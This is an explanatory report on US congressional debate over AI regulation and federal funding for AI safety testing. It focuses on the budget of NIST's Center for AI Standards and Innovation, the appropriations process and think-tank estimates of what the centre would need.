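# Federal funding for AI safety and the case for light regulation in the US Congress

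## What the dispute is about and who takes part

The United States government has made leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) a national policy. President Donald Trump's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, December 2025) tied that leadership to "national and economic security and dominance across many domains". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of the Commerce Department, is the federal office that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

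Members of Congress disagree about federal funding for AI safety and about how to regulate AI companies. Many favour light-touch regulation, which relies on voluntary standards, existing law and narrow duties rather than licences or government approval before release. Their main reasons are competition with China and the cost of compliance. Others want binding duties on the companies. Some would leave the companies mostly unregulated but fund much more testing. By early December 2026 Congress had not settled either issue. A stopgap spending law was due to expire on 11 December, and Democrats were due to take control of both chambers in January 2027.

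### Spending and rules

The debate often mixes two questions. The first is how much the government should spend on AI safety, meaning publicly funded work to measure, understand or reduce the risks of AI systems. The second is what the government should require of developers, the companies that build those systems. Congress can fund a laboratory without imposing any duty on companies, and it can impose duties without funding more testers. So a person can consistently favor high or low spending with either strict or light regulation.

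Cars are a familiar example of public testing combined with strict rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars with dummies, publishes the data and sets national standards. ABC News compared this system with the much looser one for AI. Anyone who wants AI regulated like cars also needs a large testing budget, because without measurements regulators would be guessing at what standards to set.

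Some people support high spending with light rules. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group in Washington, has proposed a national AI laboratory at the Commerce Department, alongside a stronger CAISI. Its paper *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* bases the case for the laboratory on exports, American leadership and foreign competition. None of those reasons requires a licence or a fine. Under this approach, the government pays to find out what AI systems can do, helps write good standards, and lets companies carry on with their work.

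A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, is an example of strict rules with little spending. It would ban the development of superintelligence, which scientists use to mean AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task. The penalties would match those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. Enforcing a ban would cost something, but someone who thinks a technology should not exist has little need for a laboratory to measure how well it works. Sanders may also want a bigger research budget, though his ban does not depend on one.

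The fourth combination, low spending and light rules, is roughly what the federal government does now. In September 2026 Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. At the same event the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The position makes sense if the companies know their own systems best and would lose enough in a disaster that they will police themselves.

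Funding and regulation are separate questions, but they can affect each other. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who has done the most in the House to make CAISI permanent, said at a hearing in January 2026 that its evaluations are "essential in creating a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", meaning the existing agencies that oversee particular industries, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Because the results of funded tests can later become the basis for rules, opponents of regulation have some reason to be wary of the testing budget, and supporters have some reason to start with it.

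In a Quinnipiac University poll cited in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, 71% of respondents preferred stricter AI guardrails. They could have meant more government testing, more duties on companies, or both, so it is hard to tell which approach the public prefers.

### NIST and CAISI

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency founded in 1901. NIST keeps the country's official time with atomic clocks and has had a large part in setting American standards for encryption, mobile phones and the internet (The National, *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name*, 2026). For AI, NIST develops voluntary standards, guidelines and risk-management frameworks. It is not a regulator, and companies that ignore its AI guidance break no law.

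CAISI's main technical work is model evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Testers might give a model a set of programs with known security holes and count how many holes it finds and exploits. To test the safeguards, they try to coax or trick the model into giving help that its developer trained it to refuse. Most of the interest is in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, though each bill in Congress defines them differently.

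Developers take part through agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before a model's release, assessment afterward, and joint research. CAISI can evaluate open-weight models without an agreement because anyone can download and run them. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in April 2026.

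Testing is only part of what the office has to do. In the list of tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's newest name, its staff are to:

- help write guidelines and voluntary standards for the security of AI systems;
- evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons";
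- compare American systems with those of adversaries, and search the latter for backdoors (hidden ways in) and other covert behaviour;
- coordinate evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies;
- represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

The last task puts CAISI on one side of the argument over rules, at least for rules made by foreign governments. According to NIST, Trump's AI Action Plan also gave the centre seventeen assignments. Splitting $10 million evenly among them would provide a little under $600,000 each and leave nothing for the centre's routine work.

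CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, set up to lead federal efforts on AI safety and trust. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* traces it to President Joe Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). Trump revoked that order when he returned to office in January 2025, but the institute remained. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its new mission as industry's main government contact for testing. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security," though he also said the centre would keep AI systems secure. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and news reports have since used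 the acronym CAISSI.

How much the 2025 change altered the work is debatable. Obernolte said in January 2026 that the institute and the centre had "many of the same functions", MeriTalk reported. But the emphasis moved from safety in general towards national security and competition. NIST made a similar change in May 2026 to its AI Safety Consortium, which started in 2024 with about 200 industry partners. NIST dropped "safety" from the name and shifted the group's focus towards innovation and adoption, The National reported.

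The latest renaming is different. Its legal basis is Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Trump signed on 29 September. The order, which the Hindustan Times printed in full, requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. It does not mention CAISI. NIST made the change, and the agency posted a notice that it was updating its terms "as directed", according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. The timing is consistent with the order. By 30 September NIST had retitled its general AI page, which dates from 2017, as *Super intelligence*. The centre's new name was in use by 12 October, when a Reuters report appeared as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

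The new wording did not change any duties or powers. For now, the order defines "Super Intelligence" by reference to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so the term covers ordinary software, such as film recommendation systems, as well as frontier models. It is unrelated to the superintelligence in Sanders's bill. CAISI's published tasks are nearly identical to those of June 2025, with "SI" replacing "AI". The order does not bind Congress, which still uses "artificial intelligence" in its bills.

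### The Senate forums and the 2024 roadmap

Four senators led Congress's best-known attempt to address AI spending and safety together: Democrats Chuck Schumer of New York, then the majority leader, and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Between September and December 2023, they held nine closed meetings called the AI Insight Forums. Company heads such as Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg attended the first, along with union leaders, civil rights advocates and academics. Later meetings covered single subjects, including innovation, jobs, elections, national security and the risk of catastrophe.

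In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, which made recommendations to the Senate's committees but had no legal force. Its main funding recommendation was to reach at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence as soon as possible. The senators took the figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress that reported in 2021. They suggested emergency legislation to close the gap between that sum and existing spending.

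The senators reserved no share of the $32 billion for safety. Their list of things to fund included the AI Safety Institute and NIST's testing facilities, along with basic research, computing power for universities and other items, but it gave no separate amounts for the institute or the facilities. People who cite the $32 billion as what the senators wanted to spend on safety are therefore mistaken. CAISI's current $10 million is about 0.03 per cent of that figure.

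The roadmap was even more tentative about rules. The senators asked committees to work out when, if ever, tests should be required before a model's release, and left the drafting to them. A senator could endorse the whole document without taking a position on whether developers should have to do anything. That helps explain why it stayed bipartisan and why critics who wanted binding rules found it thin. Congress did not follow it with an emergency AI spending law.

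### Who decides

Congress funds programmes in two steps. An authorisation is a law that creates a programme and may cap its spending, but it supplies no money. The money comes from an appropriation, a law passed each year. Congress can do one without the other. For fiscal year 2026, which ran from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026, it appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI, although no law had established the centre. A pending bill would establish CAISI and authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but passing it would not by itself give the centre more money. When the yearly laws are late, Congress usually passes a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies running, generally at the previous year's funding level.

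The House and Senate appropriations committees write the spending bills, and each has a subcommittee on commerce, justice and science that deals with NIST. Authorisations for NIST start in other committees. In the House, they start in the Committee on Science, Space and Technology, chaired by Brian Babin, a Texas Republican. That committee approved the CAISI bill unanimously in June 2026. The bill's sponsor, Obernolte, had earlier co-led a bipartisan House task force on AI, and the bill builds on its recommendations. The Senate counterpart is the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, chaired by Ted Cruz, also a Texas Republican. It handles much consumer and business regulation as well as science, so it deals with both of the dispute's questions. In the House, most regulation of commerce goes to the Energy and Commerce Committee instead. Democrats were due to take over all of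 these chairs in January 2027.

Much of the dispute over regulation is about preemption, which means federal law displacing state law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, even if it sets no federal rule itself. Trump aimed his December 2025 order partly at state AI laws, but a president cannot cancel state laws by executive order, so supporters of preemption need Congress. According to Roll Call, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have drafted a framework that would preempt many state AI laws and make CAISI permanent.

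The Office of Science and Technology Policy and its director, Michael Kratsios, have largely led AI policy in the White House. Kratsios supports writing CAISI into law but wants it to concentrate on standards, which he described in January 2026 as the thing NIST "is really good at", MeriTalk reported. He has also argued against new international bodies that might constrain innovation. The administration does see security risks in AI. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to work with the private sector to harden federal systems against AI-enabled attacks, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. Kratsios's office is also becoming more involved in running CAISI. Lutnick invited him and the national cyber director to help manage the centre in about April 2026, according to a report in The Information carried by CNA.

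Any rule would bind AI developers, who also supply the models that CAISI tests. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, ABC News reported. Government testing can serve a company's interest because it may reassure customers and restricts the company less than a licence would.

Advocacy groups press on both questions, sometimes together. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on emerging technology, welcomed the 2025 version of CAISI. The group's president, Brad Carson, then told lawmakers that their challenge was to give the centre "sufficient resources and authority". Congress could supply the resources through an appropriation, but it would need a different law to grant the authority.

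## How federal money reaches AI safety work, and how much arrives

CAISI has no account of its own in the federal budget. Its money comes from NIST's main research account, which also pays for fire research, a neutron laboratory and the basic science of measurement. For FY2026 Congress put $1.25 billion into that account, of which CAISI could receive at most $10 million, or 0.8 per cent. The centre's funding therefore depends on what the president requests, what two congressional committees specify, how NIST's managers allocate the money, and how late Congress is in passing the budget.

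### The request and the committee bills

Each year, agencies draft their budgets, the White House edits them, and the president sends the result to Congress as a request, which Congress is free to ignore. In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the administration asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $27 million, although it had earlier removed "safety" from the centre's name. This was the only programme increase in the NIST request. The administration wanted to cut the agency's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million, reduce quantum and biotechnology research by about a third, and end a $175 million programme that helps small manufacturers.

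Of the new money, $11 million would go to rapid testing of American and foreign models and $5 million to research and published evaluations. NIST planned 34 new posts, including five for evaluation scientists and two for specialists in offensive cyber work. Because hiring takes time, it budgeted for the equivalent of 25 full-time staff in the first year. Their pay and benefits would cost about $5 million, and most of the remaining money would go to contracts, equipment and communications. With the increase, NIST aimed to publish eight test reports on frontier systems in 2027, compared with four without it. By 2029 the figures would be twelve and five. The target counts reports regardless of how thorough they are.

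The House and Senate subcommittees on commerce, justice and science then write their own bills. Other members can only press them, through hearings and letters. In July, members could question Kratsios about the request at a House Science Committee hearing, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). In an April 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), House members urged the leading appropriators of both parties to fund NIST's AI work fully, on the grounds that it would help America keep its edge in the technology.

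Each subcommittee has a fixed total to divide, and CAISI competes for it with much larger agencies. The Senate's FY2027 bill would spend $81.1 billion, including $24.9 billion for NASA and $11.5 billion for the FBI, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The full $27 million for CAISI would be about 0.03 per cent of the total, so small that appropriators could fund it without significantly hurting other programs, but could also leave it out without many colleagues noticing.

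The House Appropriations Committee approved its FY2027 bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May 2026, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill would give NIST's research account $725 million, excluding local projects requested by members. Committee Democrats put that at $119 million below FY2026 and $4 million below the president's request.

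The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft text and explanatory statement on 12 November, six months after the House. The draft would provide $1.1 billion for NIST. Senator Susan Collins, the Maine Republican who chairs the committee, had not announced whether or when members would meet to debate the bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

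Neither total shows whether CAISI would get its extra $16 million. The House figure is so close to the request that appropriators may have accepted most of the president's priorities, including AI. They could equally have dropped CAISI's increase and used the money to make smaller cuts elsewhere. The Senate committee's summary lists AI among several fields that NIST's $1.1 billion should support but gives no amount for CAISI.

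### "Up to" and "no less than"

Once the two chambers agree on a bill, their negotiators attach a joint explanatory statement, which divides the large sums in the law among particular programmes. For FY2026, they published the agreed text on 5 January 2026. The House passed it by 397 to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, and Trump signed it on 23 January, nearly four months into the fiscal year, according to the budget newsletter writer fedbudgetguy in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*.

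That statement called for NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on its AI research and measurement work and "up to $10,000,000" to expand that work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal technology spending. The $10 million is a maximum, so the statement doesn't guarantee CAISI any particular amount.

The $55 million is a minimum for NIST's AI work, so spending $50 million would depart from the agency's instructions, but spending $70 million would not. The $10 million for CAISI is a maximum, with no minimum. NIST could give the centre $4 million, or in principle nothing, but would have to go back to the appropriators to give it $15 million. This protects NIST's AI work as a whole from the agency's other needs, while letting NIST's managers decide CAISI's share.

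Neither phrase has quite the force of law. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that when Congress appropriates a lump sum, committee language about how to spend it is not legally binding. Agencies follow it anyway, because the people who wrote it will write next year's bill. Appropriators also limit how much money an agency can move between programmes without consulting them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, which accompanies a different FY2027 bill, counts any item with a dollar amount in the law or the accompanying reports as a separate programme. It requires an agency that wants to shift funds to explain the increases and reductions in detail. The bill that funds NIST has long included similar limits.

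The $55 million covers all of NIST's AI research and measurement, including CAISI's $10 million, and the House members' letter describes the split in the same way. The two figures are often confused. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026) says that CAISI received $55 million, its largest allocation ever, and calls the sum an operating budget. But NIST presented the administration's FY2027 request of $27 million as an increase, and it would have been a cut of about half if CAISI already had $55 million.

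NIST gives the centre's existing budget as $11 million, $1 million over the ceiling, and does not say how it reached that figure. The $947,000 that NIST added for inflation when it calculated the starting point for FY2027 would account for nearly all of the difference, but that adjustment covers its entire AI programme, not just the centre. For most purposes the two figures can be treated as the same budget.

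### What NIST does with the money

After the president signs the law, the agency has to tell Congress how it will divide the money. The consultancy Strategic Partnerships reports that the FY2026 act requires such a plan from NIST, and that NIST's final $1.85 billion was nearly $700 million more than the year before.

Very little of that increase was available to CAISI. According to NIST's budget submission, $663 million of the FY2026 total was earmarks, which Congress assigns to named projects outside the agency's usual programmes. The budget for NIST's own laboratories fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million, according to a March presentation on its plans for the year (NIST, 2026). Managers protected critical and emerging technologies, the category that includes AI, along with cybersecurity, communications networks and measurement services, and made the cuts elsewhere in the agency.

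That choice kept AI funding at $56 million, slightly above the $55 million floor that Congress set. Congress let the director decide how to divide the money, so another director could have met the floor and given CAISI less.

An appropriation is only permission to spend. An agency then obligates the money by making binding commitments, such as signing contracts or paying salaries. In FY2025 NIST had $51 million for AI and obligated $38.2 million, about three-quarters. It had 81 AI positions that year but the equivalent of only 67 full-time staff, which may explain part of the gap. NIST can carry unspent research money forward, and it planned to obligate about $70 million on AI in FY2026, about $14 million more than that year's appropriation.

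NIST did not use all the money it had for AI, which is a reasonable objection to a larger CAISI budget. But the figures cover the entire AI programme and do not show whether the centre itself left any money unspent. They also come from a year of upheaval. Trump had just revoked the order behind the institute, Lutnick renamed it in June, and Congress settled the budget almost halfway through the year.

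### When Congress is late

Congress had passed none of its regular FY2027 spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October 2026. Trump had signed a continuing resolution on 2 September that keeps programmes going until 11 December, largely at FY2026 funding levels, according to Congressional Research Service analysis cited in The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026).

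Under the stopgap, CAISI operates at an annual rate of about $10 million while its $27 million request is pending. That gives it roughly $2 million for the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December. A stopgap usually bars agencies from starting activities that Congress did not fund the year before, and cautious managers also delay permanent hiring because they do not know what their budget will be in the spring. CAISI therefore cannot sensibly start filling the 34 new posts.

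In late November the White House sent Congress a list of exceptions, known as anomalies, that it wanted in the next stopgap. News items published with Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* mention munitions, a battleship and the Golden Dome missile defence system among the requests. They also report a warning from Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, that Congress had yet to settle its overall spending totals as the shutdown deadline approached. Without those totals, the subcommittees cannot finish the bill that funds NIST. The list suggests that the White House expected another stopgap rather than a full set of spending laws by 11 December.

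If Congress postpones the decision into January, the newly elected Congress will make it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports incoming Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new leaders could revise the November draft or start again. They could also extend the stopgap for the rest of the year, which would keep CAISI's funding at its current level.

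Congress never passed the regular FY2025 spending bill that would have contained the increase the Biden administration sought for AI work at NIST. As a result, NIST's laboratory budget stayed at the previous year's $857.2 million. Accounts of the request usually put the increase at $47.7 million, with the new safety institute as a main beneficiary.

The institute's one other early source of money was reportedly a $10 million loan in 2024 from the Technology Modernization Fund. The General Services Administration runs the fund, which finances improvements to agencies' computer systems. Agencies normally repay at least part of such loans from later budgets, so a loan is a weak substitute for an appropriation. NIST's accounts for FY2025 include a $4.3 million transfer from the General Services Administration for "IT modernization", which may be part of the loan, though NIST does not name the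 fund.

### The figures from FY2024 to FY2027

The FY2026 cycle shows how much funding can change between proposal and law. The administration wanted to cut NIST by $325 million from its FY2025 level, while a House subcommittee raised the agency's budget to $1.28 billion, as MeriTalk reported. The Senate committee voted 19 to 10 for $1.6 billion (Friedman, 2025, *Senate appropriators advance fiscal 2026 spending bill*). The final law exceeded both the House and Senate figures, mainly because of the earmarks.

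| Year and item | President's request | House committee | Senate committee | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024, CAISI | — | — | — | up to $10 million |
| FY2025, NIST's AI work, including CAISI | $47.7 million more | — | — | $51 million |
| FY2026, CAISI | — | — | — | up to $10 million |
| FY2026, NIST's AI work | — | — | — | at least $55 million |
| FY2026, all of NIST | about $830 million | $1.28 billion | $1.6 billion | $1.85 billion |
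| FY2027, CAISI | $27 million | — | — | pending |
| FY2027, NIST's AI work | $73 million | — | — | pending |
| FY2027, all of NIST | $854 million | $725 million, research account only, without local projects | $1.1 billion | pending |

A dash marks a missing figure, not zero. The FY2024 request has no amount for CAISI because the institute did not exist when the White House wrote it.

Congress set the same ceiling for the centre in FY2024 and FY2026, under two different presidents. That ceiling is half the yearly amount that the pending House bill would authorise.

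### Science grants, computing and defence

University research on AI safety depends more on the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine. Congress gives the foundation large sums for broad areas, and panels of scientists help it choose among researchers' proposals. There is no fixed national amount for AI safety. The foundation has sometimes run dedicated competitions, such as Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which began in 2023 with about $20 million, some of it from private donors. Other safety projects win grants under general computer science headings.

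The foundation's total budget therefore matters to safety researchers, and it is in dispute. Trump asked for $3.96 billion for FY2027, a cut of 55 per cent from $8.75 billion, with the remaining money concentrated on AI, quantum science and a few other priorities. The House committee settled on $7 billion and the Senate draft has about $8.83 billion, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group that opposes the cuts. The difference between the two chambers' figures is more than 180 times CAISI's ceiling. If half of 1 per cent of the Senate's amount went to AI safety, that would be about $44 million, over four times what CAISI can receive.

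Agencies can also fail to award grants that Congress has funded. By mid-April 2026 the NSF had made 613 awards in the fiscal year, about 20 per cent of the number at the same point in each year from FY2021 to FY2024, and had awarded about a third as much money. APS News' *NSF lags in grant awards and Trump again proposes deep cuts* (2026) took these counts from Grant Witness, a group that tracks federal grants, and found the same pattern in every directorate. An AI safety researcher with a good proposal could therefore have gone without money that spring even though Congress had rejected most of the cuts. Agencies often make many awards late in the year, so the April figures do not show how much the NSF spent over the full year. The Senate's draft FY2027 bill would add requirements for releasing funding opportunities on time, which suggests that appropriators were worried.

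The foundation also leads the National AI Research Resource, a shared service that gives researchers computing power, data and AI models they could not otherwise afford. Congress gave it $30 million for FY2026, according to ARI, which had lobbied for the money. That is three times CAISI's ceiling. The resource can help safety research a good deal, since university groups need machines that can run a large model to study how it behaves, but it is equally open to people who want to predict crop yields or build a better model.

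The Defense Department's FY2027 request included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The administration sought the money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by simple majority, and Congress had not approved it. The request is 4,600 times CAISI's ceiling, but it mostly shows how much the government would consider spending on AI in general.

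Some defence research addresses safety. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, has run a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception. It studied how to protect machine-learning systems from inputs designed to fool them, such as a pattern that makes a camera misread a vehicle. This work could also be classed as reliability or security research. The military also tests AI within larger weapons programmes, where the cost of testing may not be listed separately, and some of the budget is secret, so a public total for defence AI safety would leave out a lot of spending.

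### The share of all federal AI research

Official tallies in recent years have put federal AI research outside defence in the low billions of dollars a year. If the total is taken as $3 billion, CAISI's ceiling is about a third of 1 per cent of it, and all of NIST's AI work is a little under 2 per cent. These percentages are rough because agencies differ in what they count as AI research, particularly when a biologist or physicist uses a model as a tool, but they would be small for any plausible total.

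In July 2026 the administration pledged $5 billion to increase the use of AI in government-backed science. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports both the pledge and a warning from Kratsios that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. The $5 billion is 500 times CAISI's yearly ceiling of $10 million, but it is a pledge rather than an appropriation, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If the overall research budget does shrink, some of the money may come out of other science.

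The pledge is for research done with AI, such as using a model to find new battery materials. That research does little to show whether the model would help someone make a nerve agent. Some overlap with safety work is likely, because scientists who rely on AI need to know when it is wrong. But counting the pledge as safety spending would make federal safety spending look hundreds of times larger without adding any testers at CAISI.

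The federal budget does not separate AI safety research from other AI research, and much of the work would be hard to classify. Research on why a model makes mistakes, for example, can make the model both safer and more useful to customers. Since 2025 officials have also preferred the terms "security", "standards" and "innovation", so a search for "safety" in budget documents would miss much of CAISI's testing.

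In the centre's FY2027 request, for example, hardly anyone would dispute that the $11 million for rapid tests of dangerous capabilities is safety spending. The other $5 million is for research and published evaluations of frontier models, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Some of those evaluations might look for hidden political censorship in a Chinese model, which many people would call a safety matter and many others would not. NIST does not break down the $5 million further.

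Any estimate of federal AI safety spending depends heavily on which programs are counted. For FY2026, CAISI alone accounts for up to $10 million. Including the rest of NIST's AI work raises the total to at least $55 million, and adding the National AI Research Resource brings it to $85 million. NSF grants and defence research would increase it further, but no agency publishes the amount.

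## Estimates of what the federal testing centre would need

CAISI's $10 million ceiling is a poor guide to what its work would cost. Congress set the same amount before and after the administration's AI Action Plan gave the centre seventeen assignments, so the figure is very unlikely to be based on the cost of those assignments.

In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on science and technology policy, estimated the staff, computing and other spending required for the tasks in the plan and in Lutnick's 2025 announcement. The estimate was $26 million a year for a "limited" CAISI and $84 million for an "equipped" one. The institute put the centre's current funding at $15 million rather than $10 million because it included half of the $10 million Technology Modernization Fund loan, which covers FY2025 and FY2026.

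### What the two versions could do

The limited CAISI would mainly run core evaluations on new American and foreign models, checking for hacking ability, Chinese state propaganda, hidden backdoors and the ability to help with weapons of mass destruction. It would also write baseline standards, send a small team to international standards bodies and do basic research on how other countries use AI. It would have no staff for hackathons or joint projects with the Pentagon's research agency, and little time to advise the intelligence agencies on what to collect about foreign AI projects.

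With $84 million, CAISI could do all of this and run a wider set of tests more often. It could also help set up a centre where banks, utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure report AI-enabled attacks, so that others can fix the same weakness before they are attacked. Some of these extra tasks are only loosely related to testing models. A member of Congress who mainly wants to know whether a new model can help someone build a weapon might be satisfied with the limited version.

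The administration's $27 million request for FY2027 almost matches the limited version. The Institute for Progress objects that officials drew up the request before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were much better at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own.

### How the $84 million adds up

The institute sorted the tasks into four workstreams and estimated their total cost at $52 million in the equipped version. It assumed each technical employee would cost about $350,000 a year, so $52 million would pay for roughly 150 people if all of it went on staff.

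| Workstream | Yearly cost | Staff at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring the field and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | about 150 |

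Developing evaluations and standards takes nearly half the money. For a hacking test, engineers have to build a realistic network, plant weaknesses in it and check that a high score reflects ability outside the test. Running the test also takes a lot of work. The same model can do much better with different tools and instructions, so testers try several combinations. They then read hundreds of pages of output to check whether the model really solved the problems and whether any failures were due to broken questions.

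The institute expects the engineering work to be heaviest at the start, because a finished test can run for years before it needs a major update. Once the tests are built, engineers could switch to running them. That lifespan seems optimistic for hacking tests, where a stronger model may get nearly full marks soon after the test is ready.

The $350,000 covers salary, benefits and the other internal costs of employing someone at NIST. The institute started with $195,200, the top of the highest grade on the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplied it by 1.8, a figure it derived from NIST's budget.

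The remaining $32 million is for support staff, overhead, contractors and computing. The institute allowed roughly one support employee for every six to ten technical ones. For 150 technical staff, that means 15 to 25 more people costing $5 million to $9 million, which brings staff costs to between $57 million and $61 million. A 10 per cent buffer for other overhead raises this to between $63 million and $67 million. Contracts and grants add 10 per cent of that sum and computing another 8 per cent, for a total of $74 million to $79 million.

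This is $5 million to $10 million less than the institute's total. With the same percentages, the total would reach $84 million only if leadership and support cost almost $13 million, enough for about 36 people, or one for every four technical staff. The institute also describes its total inconsistently, as "at least $84 million" in the summary and "up to $84M" in the appendix.

NIST's FY2027 budget request allows a rough check on the cost per person. NIST asked for $16 million for CAISI and 34 new posts, or about $470,000 a post including contracts and equipment. At that rate, $84 million would support about 180 people, within the 165 to 185 implied by the institute's figures. The cost per person therefore looks reasonable, but it is harder to check whether CAISI needs that many people.

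### Changing the assumptions

The institute used the same salary for everyone, $195,200, and acknowledges that this overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. That salary is the top of the range NIST advertised for a CAISI post in December 2025, which started at $120,579. If the average salary were about $158,000, the middle of that range, the total would fall to about $68 million.

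Pay could also be higher. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, says in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that federal salaries top out at around $250,000. If everyone earned that much, the total would be about $108 million. This is a little too high because it assumes that overhead, such as the cost of desks, rises with pay.

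The overhead estimate may be too high. The 1.8 multiplier already includes NIST's internal costs, so the extra 10 per cent could count some of them twice. Without that 10 per cent, the total would be about $76 million.

The estimate for computing looks too low. An 8 per cent share comes to a little under $6 million a year, or about $38,000 for each technical employee, and testers could use that up quickly if they need to try a model in many configurations. Raising the share to 25 per cent would bring the total to about $96 million. CAISI could avoid some of this expense by borrowing time on other agencies' supercomputers, but someone would still have to pay for the machines.

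The institute notes that the AI Action Plan doesn't require any agency to act. Congress could decide that it doesn't want everything on the task list. Dropping the work on sharing findings, international standards and industry coordination, along with its share of the other costs, would cut the total to about $68 million. The institute responds that test results are of limited use if nobody outside the office hears about them. That is fair, but publishing a report costs much less than $10 million.

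Several of these changes could apply at once. With mid-range salaries, no overhead buffer and no outreach work, CAISI would cost about $50 million. With $250,000 salaries and the larger computing share, it would cost about $123 million. The model is too rough to show that $84 million is better than $70 million or $100 million, but even the lowest of these estimates is about five times the current ceiling.

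The estimate also comes from an advocate, the Institute for Progress, whose *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year. To build the model, the institute's staff talked to members of leading AI evaluation organisations, who tend to think evaluation is valuable, and compared their numbers with staffing at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The institute points out that its total is similar to the budgets of peer organisations, but given how it built the model, this isn't independent confirmation.

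Not all of the paper's staffing estimates are inflated. It assigns few staff to testing general abilities, which companies already do well, and keeps its estimate low for research on backdoors, where, according to the paper, CAISI could usefully employ many more people. It also compares $84 million to the price of one F-35A fighter jet. The comparison is a good argument that the government could afford the money, but it is irrelevant to how many testers CAISI needs.

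### Obernolte's figure and Kratsios's answer

Representative Obernolte suggested a slightly higher figure at a House Science Committee hearing in July 2026, saying the resources "truly needed" would be "closer to $100 million a year", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is five times what his CAISI bill would authorise, and the same amount as in an amendment he had withdrawn a month earlier.

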